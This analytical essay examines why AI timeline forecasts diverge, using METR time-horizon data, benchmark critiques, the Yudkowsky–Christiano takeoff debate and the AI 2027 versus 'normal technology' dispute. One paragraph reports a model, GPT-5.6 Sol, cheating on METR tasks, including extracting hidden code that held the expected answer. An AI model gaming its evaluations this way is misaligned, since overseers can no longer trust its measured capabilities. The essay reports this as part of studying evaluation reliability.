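At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, which METR put at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729. On 14 January the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Five weeks later METR added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered her forecast much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12 hours literally because the interval ran from 5.3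 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein as warning that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

In May, METR added the early Mythos model. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 95% interval for the model's time horizon was 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR now warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

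METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and the agents' attempts. They show how much an estimate might change with another set of similar tasks, but leave out other uncertainties, such as what counts as success.

That question became pressing in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

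| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | |

The second interval extends to nearly six years of full-time work because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Since that judgment relies partly on the trend, it isn't independent evidence that the trend continued.

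METR published its next update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that those capabilities are increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when a task required judgment. For example, METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

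### From 16 hours to a month of work

The readings from the spring can support a wide range of dates. To grow from 16 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, the 50% time horizon would have to double about 3.4 times, or log₂(167/16).

METR's January figures give three doubling times. The time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. If growth continues at one of these rates, the wait from the Mythos measurement is:

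| Starting time horizon | 89 days | 131 days | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 13 months | 18 months | 28 months |
| 16 hours | 10 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| 55 hours | 5 months | 7 months | 10 months |

These figures show the range the data allow if growth stays exponential. They don't give the probability that it will, so they are not a forecast. The extreme values are also less plausible than the middle ones, because each requires both an unusual starting value and the fastest or slowest growth. The starting value and the growth rate are also related. If the Mythos model's time horizon was really 55 hours, recent growth was faster than METR's January estimates imply.

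The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. With the old collection, the doubling time was 165 days measured from 2023 and 109 days measured from 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

A forecaster with no reason to prefer one of the three rates could keep all of them and give a range of 10 to 22 months. Two forecasters who did this would agree. If one instead chose 89 days and the other 196, they would appear to disagree by a year, even though they had read the same page and neither could show that the other's choice was wrong.

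A month of work is an arbitrary target. At METR's three rates, a 50% time horizon of 16 hours would grow to one year of work in 20 to 45 months. A forecaster who requires three years of work instead of one adds log₂3, or about 1.6 doublings, which take another 5 to 10 months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% lowers the starting point from 16 hours to about 3.1 hours, which adds 2.4 doublings, or 7 to 15 months.

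The growth rate may also change. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power, because spending on it can outpace total spending only while its share is small. The post nevertheless gives a median of three years until AGI. If the doubling time started at 89 days and lengthened to 196 after two doublings, the time horizon would reach a month of work in 15 months and a year of work in 38 months, compared with 10 and 20 months if the doubling time stayed at 89 days.

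Growth could also speed up if AI systems helped build their successors. Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would then reach a month of work in 13 months, instead of 15 at a constant doubling time, a small difference given how noisy the measurements are. It would reach three years of work in 26 months instead of 37, and become infinite in about three and a half years. METR found that exponential growth fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also becomes infinite at a finite date, but that test doesn't cover later models.

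### Whether every doubling is an equal step

All these calculations assume that going from one hour to two is as much progress as going from 100 hours to 200. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 AI systems to test the related assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

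The leading models passed through the flat part of the curve between 2023 and 2025. METR's estimates rise from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Fithian is right, some of the rapid doubling in those years came from the measurement scale, and future doublings may be harder. But the scale would not explain the growth from one hour to 16 hours.

Errors in the human times affect the growth rate less than they affect the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were much less certain, since a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every human time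 by 2.3 would move the whole trend up without changing its slope, and would change the date of a month-long time horizon by 4 to 8 months. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues more generally that no measure of AI capability has units that each represent the same amount of improvement, and that we would need such a measure to say that AI is speeding up. Suppose three models, released a year apart, have time horizons of one, two and four hours. Progress has sped up if we measure it in hours, since the gains are one hour and then two, but it has been steady if we count doublings. If the second doubling was harder to achieve than the first, it may also represent more improvement, in which case progress sped up even though the doublings came at a steady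 rate. Bob and Carly can therefore agree that each model is better than the last but disagree about whether progress is accelerating.

### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the care that METR took over its tasks but rejects human time as a measure of their difficulty and 50% success as the standard. He also dismisses a prediction, based on METR's chart, that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most messy tasks longer than an hour. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that the human times come from a small and biased sample, and that METR's tasks seldom involve other people or AI agents, scarce resources, or mistakes with serious consequences.

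A forecaster can't tell from these criticisms how much to adjust her dates. Naam tries to work this out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using records from inside AI companies. He estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The task lengths predicted from benchmark scores were 41 times as long as his estimate for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

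A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If it stayed constant, AI would reach any given time horizon on ordinary research work 15 to 33 months after reaching it on the benchmark. Part of the gap may also be a difference in units. Naam reports an estimate that experts in a field may finish METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as the people whose times METR used. This could account for most of the gap, leaving a factor of about three for the messiness of real work.

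Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. But the company's data look different at other success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

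A rough calculation shows how both descriptions can be right. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and draw a curve like METR's through the two success rates for each month, the 50% time horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, while the 80% time horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. Agents got much better at long tasks, but the curve became flatter, so they gained little reliability on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they describe tasks much shorter than those in the data. Still, someone who wants an assistant to attempt difficult projects and someone who needs work that she doesn't have to check would reasonably describe the same seven months differently.

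Success also varied by type of work. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code to run and serve models. The research organisation Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics. Companies have concentrated on these fields, and programs can easily check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

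### Why many dates moved in November

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In November 2026 he wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and describes a METR report on Anthropic, released on 5 November, as the most influential new evidence behind such warnings.

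Anthropic combines benchmark scores into an index of its models' capabilities. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of the acceleration was about 2, though it thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of this to the use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caveats that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

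The index can also support different extrapolations. According to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by growth at the old rate, but Anthropic's unreleased models made that interpretation untenable. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) replotted the data and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. That rate is within METR's interval, but the difference would matter for long-range dates. METR's time horizon would reach a year of work 16 months after the Mythos measurement if it grew at 1.9 times the rate implied by its 131-day doubling time, 18 months after at 1.63 times that rate, and 30 months after with no lasting acceleration.

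Anthropic redacted most of the findings that METR considered most useful, so readers have METR's range of 1.3 to 3 but not much of the evidence behind it. A reader who shared METR's prior and trusted its reasoning could still learn from the range, as Carly learns from Bob's forecast. Someone who doubts METR's independence, because it needs Anthropic's cooperation, will update less on it. If METR's staff and outside sceptics now disagree, private information may be part of the cause.

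Zvi was surprised that the report surprised so many people, since the companies had already described rapid progress. He had updated his views earlier, so he needed to change them less now. How much someone changes their views after a report depends on what they expected it to contain, so the size of the change is by itself a poor measure of how much weight they give the evidence.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the probability that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, but not far below, while the AI Futures Project puts it higher. They disagree about whether this is more likely than not, even if their probabilities are only a few points apart.

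### Which event and which date

The same post by Zvi distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do every digital task. Forecasts of "AGI" often refer to other events. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has given a median of 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has given a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Part of the 13-year gap may come from the difference between the two events, since a system might be able to learn every job before companies use it to do all the work.

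Readers can also mistake different summaries of one forecast, such as its most likely year and its median, for different opinions. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo published a probability distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then, and his median was 2030. He gave about a 10% chance to dates before 2027 or so and another 10% to dates after 2050. His November statement was about a different event, an intelligence explosion, so subtracting one date from the other doesn't show how much he changed his mind.

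The mean date can be later still. Suppose Carly gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving in 2028, 25% in 2031, 25% in 2036 and 20% in 2060. Her most likely year is 2028, her median is 2031 and her mean is 2037. If she moved the last 20% from 2060 to 2100, her most likely year and median would stay the same, but her mean would become 2045. If she gave any probability to "never", she would have no mean date. Two forecasters with identical beliefs can therefore give dates six or even 14 years apart if one quotes a median and the other a mean.

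### What the measurements cannot explain

These differences in starting value, growth rate and target can explain much of the disagreement about the next few years. At one extreme, a month-long time horizon arrives 5 months after the spring of 2026. At the other, someone who starts from 8.5 hours, uses the 196-day doubling time and requires three years of work gets a date about five years away, in 2031. If she also applies Naam's 33-fold gap to ordinary work and assumes it stays constant, her date moves to early 2034.

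Different readings of METR's chart can't easily explain a date such as 2050, the expert panel's median for AGI if it arrives this century. To go from 16 hours to three years of work by 2050, the time horizon would have to double only once every 2.8 years, about five times as slowly as METR's slowest rate. Even with Naam's gap added, each doubling would take 21 months. A forecaster who gives this date probably has reasons beyond a more cautious reading of the chart. She may expect a long slowdown, or think that AGI requires abilities that METR's tasks don't measure.

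Suppose Bob and Carly both give AGI by 2032 a probability of 20%, and METR then reports a month-long time horizon in 2027. Bob thinks this result is four times as likely if AGI is coming by 2032 as if it isn't, so he moves to 50%. Carly expects progress on well-defined software tasks either way, so she considers the result equally likely in both cases and stays at 20%. Narrowing METR's interval from 8.5–55 hours to 15–17 hours wouldn't resolve their disagreement. To raise her estimate, Carly would have to see agents succeed at work nobody had prepared for them, where someone has to decide what the task is and whether the result is any good.

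## Two public disputes about the pace of AI

Carly knows what she would have to see before she raised her estimate. Some real opponents have tried in public to name the events that would change theirs. The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano did so in 2021, as did the opposing groups who wrote two widely read essays in 2025. These two cases were chosen because the participants wrote so much down, so they can't show how common any cause of disagreement is.

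### A smooth rise or a threshold

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds" passage by passage, and the two then argued about it online. They expected AI to become powerful in quite different ways (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful, so that the world would have very powerful AI before it had incredibly powerful AI. As a test of this claim, he predicted that world output would double within some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubled within a single year. His forecast was gradual only compared with Yudkowsky's. Christiano expected AI at some point to double the speed of AI research, and thought the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three.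 If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only a year.

Yudkowsky expected the economy to keep growing by about 5% a year until an AI crossed some threshold and the world ended almost at once. He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from doubling the economy before then. He accepted that the technology might improve gradually, but denied that its effects had to. In a nuclear pile, for example, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each is 0.999 times as large as the one before, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky also pointed out that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world.

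Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting apes for usefulness, whereas companies will design AI to be useful at every stage. He also expected the industry to have spent trillions of dollars on research by then, leaving few large improvements that were still easy to find.

Yudkowsky and Christiano interpreted the same public history differently. Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, a break in the trend. Christiano thought progress in Go would look smooth after accounting for how much more DeepMind had spent on it. In a follow-up conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. They also disagreed about Codex, OpenAI's new programming model. Yudkowsky said it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano called it a radically better demonstration that was still not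 useful, and he expected a gradual rise in usefulness to begin that way.

Christiano and Yudkowsky could not settle this with a graph because they did not agree on what to plot. Christiano suggested the computing power needed for a fixed task, or the quality of results for a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought these would be interesting to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important.

### Looking for an event to bet on

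Christiano wanted to bet on what would happen by 2025, but both men expected much the same from the next few years, such as better coding assistants. Yudkowsky's confident predictions were about AI that had already passed the threshold, and almost any earlier development was compatible with them. Christiano's test was about the economy shortly before the threshold, so if Yudkowsky was right, he could collect his winnings only when the world was about to end.

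Each also had trouble working out what the other's view implied. Yudkowsky thought Christiano should consider three events more likely than Yudkowsky himself did: a four-year doubling of the world economy, ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, and $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on the first. He didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on one model until after the dangerous period.

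They eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. Christiano first thought that a gold medal for an AI by 2025 was out of reach, but raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, restated both men's forecasts:

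| Event at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 8% | at least 16% |
| An AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | no forecast |

The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to its time limits.

### What the gold medal was worth

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI had solved five of the Olympiad's six problems. Both scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, so the answer to the gold question was yes. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the Olympiad certified Google DeepMind's result, while OpenAI, which had not entered, evaluated its own model. Neither AI solved problem 6, the hardest under the rule Christiano had set, so that year's result did not count against his 4% forecast.

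The two forecasts for gold give these likelihood ratios:

- gold: 0.16/0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour
- no gold: 0.92/0.84 ≈ 1.1 in Christiano's favour

An observer who had trusted both men equally would now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Without a gold medal, she would have favoured Christiano by only 1.1 to 1, because both had expected that outcome. Christiano expressed this as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky if there was a gold medal and an eighth of a bit for himself if there wasn't. An observer who had favoured Christiano by 10 to 1 would still favour him by 5 to 1. She would need seven independent results like this one to go from 10 to 1 for Christiano to 10 to 1 for Yudkowsky.

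Even a factor of two may be too large an update. A commenter objected that neither man had spent much time on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. The ratio compares two people's guesses about mathematics, neither of which followed from a theory of abrupt or continuous progress.

Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his own views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", meaning an abrupt one, from 30% to 50%. Together with his 8% for gold, these figures show how strongly he associated a gold medal with an abrupt takeoff:

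P(gold | abrupt) = 0.5 × 0.08 / 0.3 ≈ 13%

P(gold | not abrupt) = 0.5 × 0.08 / 0.7 ≈ 6%

The ratio is about 2.3. Without a gold medal, his probability of an abrupt takeoff would have had to fall only to about 28%. The same ratio would raise another person's probability from 5% to 11%, or from 95% to 98%. One such result can therefore move an undecided person a long way, but two people who start near opposite ends will still be far apart.

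Those were his expectations in 2022, and what happened in 2025 gives reasons to update less. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the exam's problems were unusually uneven in difficulty. On a scale kept by a coach of the American team, the five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50. Google had already announced in May that its model had solved a problem rated 30 from another competition. On this account, the new systems improved mainly in reliability, since they had a single attempt and made no logical errors in the five proofs.

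*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) draws a much larger conclusion from the same scores, because OpenAI said it had used general-purpose methods without tools on a kind of problem whose answers are hard to check. Prediction market prices had also implied that a gold medal was unlikely that year.

The yes-or-no question doesn't capture most of what these two readings disagree about. Google's more specialised system had scored 28 points in 2024, with more time than the contest allows. Steady improvement that happened to cross a fixed threshold could explain a rise from 28 to 35, so the medal is better evidence that mathematical ability arrived early than that progress is abrupt. The change from specialised to general systems may matter more, but neither man had made a forecast about it.

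### What kept Yudkowsky and Christiano apart

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed partly because they were not forecasting quite the same event. Yudkowsky had referred to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the July contest. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano commented on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He said he would have given about 10% to a version that let an AI attempt the 2025 problems until December, and much more to a version that allowed any past Olympiad. The 10% figure would have lowered the likelihood ratio from 2 to 1.6. After the July result, the two did not need to argue over which version counted.

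Yudkowsky's report was also coarse. He said "at least 16%" and that he would have to think longer before saying how much higher. After e-mailing him, Christiano treated the figure as exactly 16%. If Yudkowsky's probability had been 30%, the ratio would have been nearly 4. We can only guess whether he had no exact probability, which would call for a set of priors, or simply hadn't worked it out and needed more time to think.

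Yudkowsky and Christiano also interpreted AlphaGo and Codex differently, but the record doesn't show why. Each knew the other's Olympiad forecast, and neither moved his own closer to it. Different priors would explain this, and so would distrust of each other's judgment. Yudkowsky said that people who accepted arguments like Christiano's were repeatedly surprised by events, and Christiano thought that Yudkowsky's views had predicted the years from 2015 to 2020 badly. The exchange doesn't show how much of their disagreement came from priors and how much from distrust.

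### Two essays from April 2025

The second dispute concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research and strong AGI follows in 2027. This dispute is less about whether progress is continuous. Three of the scenario's authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, expect continuous progress that accelerates dramatically once AI does all the research. They think companies will more likely than not reach superintelligence within a decade.

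In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the economy profoundly but gradually, because people and organisations take time to adopt a technology, however capable it is. They also doubt that automated research would lead to superintelligence, since AI systems would still need data and feedback from the real world, which better algorithms can't supply.

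Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of the essay's theses. Two concern pace: that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, and that AI progress has strict "speed limits". The others are about whether superintelligence is a meaningful idea and how to deal with AI's risks.

At a workshop in July 2025, members of both groups spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and to their surprise they found none. In November Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, set out what they shared. By "strong AGI" they meant AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. They agreed that:

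- Until strong AGI exists, AI will behave like a normal technology. If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, it will not.
- AI could outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

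They also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems reliably follow human values, that AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that governments should watch for a secret acceleration of AI research.

### Where their expectations part

The differences in the joint statement mostly concern the 2030s and later.

| | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Kapoor and Narayanan |
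|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 | not soon |
| AI handles everyday tasks without spectacular failures | plausibly within 5 years, probably within 10 | much later |
| Jobs that people do better than the best AI | few or none once strong AGI exists | many for at least 50 years |
| Full automation of AI research | rapid acceleration | bottlenecks outside the laboratory |

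The first agreement on their list is that the arrival of strong AGI within a decade would mean the "normal technology" view had failed. The two sides disagree about how likely that is, so whether it will happen is close to an ideal dividing question. But it is a poor question for settling the dispute early, because answering it means waiting to see whether strong AGI arrives.

Everyday reliability could provide evidence sooner, perhaps by 2030, but the strength of that evidence depends on what probabilities the two groups meant by their words. Suppose "plausibly within 5 years" means a 40% chance of reliable AI by 2030, and "much later" means a 5% chance. Reliable AI by then would favour Kokotajlo's side by 8 to 1. If the words mean 15% and 10%, it would favour his side by only 1.5 to 1. Both pairs of numbers seem compatible with what the two groups wrote. The Olympiad question was a weaker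 test of anyone's worldview, but both men had given probabilities for it.

Some of the agreement may be equally loose. Everyone accepted that strong AGI would probably not come before 2029, but Kokotajlo's side did so "only barely", and his own median was 2030. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept the same sentence with far more confidence, much as Bob and Carly can both say "likely" when Bob means 0.6 and Carly means 0.9. Kokotajlo probably no longer accepts the sentence, given his November 2026 statement about 2027.

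### Grading the scenario

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have graded their own predictions, and they estimate that progress ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* during 2025 and closer to 75% by July 2026. At a constant 65%, an event that the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen in the middle of 2029, and at 75% it would happen at the end of 2028. A constant percentage is a crude assumption because progress in the scenario speeds up sharply, so a short delay before the acceleration would postpone everything after it by about the same amount.

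Whether a grade below 100% favours Kapoor and Narayanan depends on how fast they expected the same measures to rise, and they had not committed to a rate. In the joint statement of November 2025, about seven months into the graded period, they too expected rapid gains on benchmarks. They did not think such gains meant that AI was close to replacing people, because they consider benchmarks a poor measure of the work they are supposed to represent. They think an AI could fix the software bugs in a benchmark better than any engineer and still be unable to do an engineer's job. As far as the grade depends on benchmark scores, both 65% and 75% are compatible with their position.

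Kokotajlo's side also sees a gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness, but thinks it is smaller. They regard some tests, including one of research engineering, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. The two sides disagree about what public evidence means, and both have said so in print.

The two groups may also mean different things by "strong AGI", despite their shared definition. Kapoor and colleagues report that Kapoor and Narayanan regard AGI as a property of a system and its surroundings together, so they don't think anyone could build it in a laboratory alone. If a company had a system that passed every test but that nobody had yet used in ordinary work, Kokotajlo might say that strong AGI had arrived while Kapoor and Narayanan said it had not. This has not happened, so we can only guess how much of the gap between their dates comes from the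 definition.

It is also a guess that they started from different priors. Narayanan and Kapoor reason from earlier technologies, while Kokotajlo's group reasons from what would follow if AI did the research. They may differ as much in method as in prior probabilities. In a guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that it is hard for someone committed to one worldview to understand another.

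They do, however, consider their thesis more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Both groups expected partial automation to speed up research, "but not dramatically so". That wording also leaves room for dispute, because neither group had said in advance whether a rough doubling, like the one METR estimated at Anthropic, would be dramatic.
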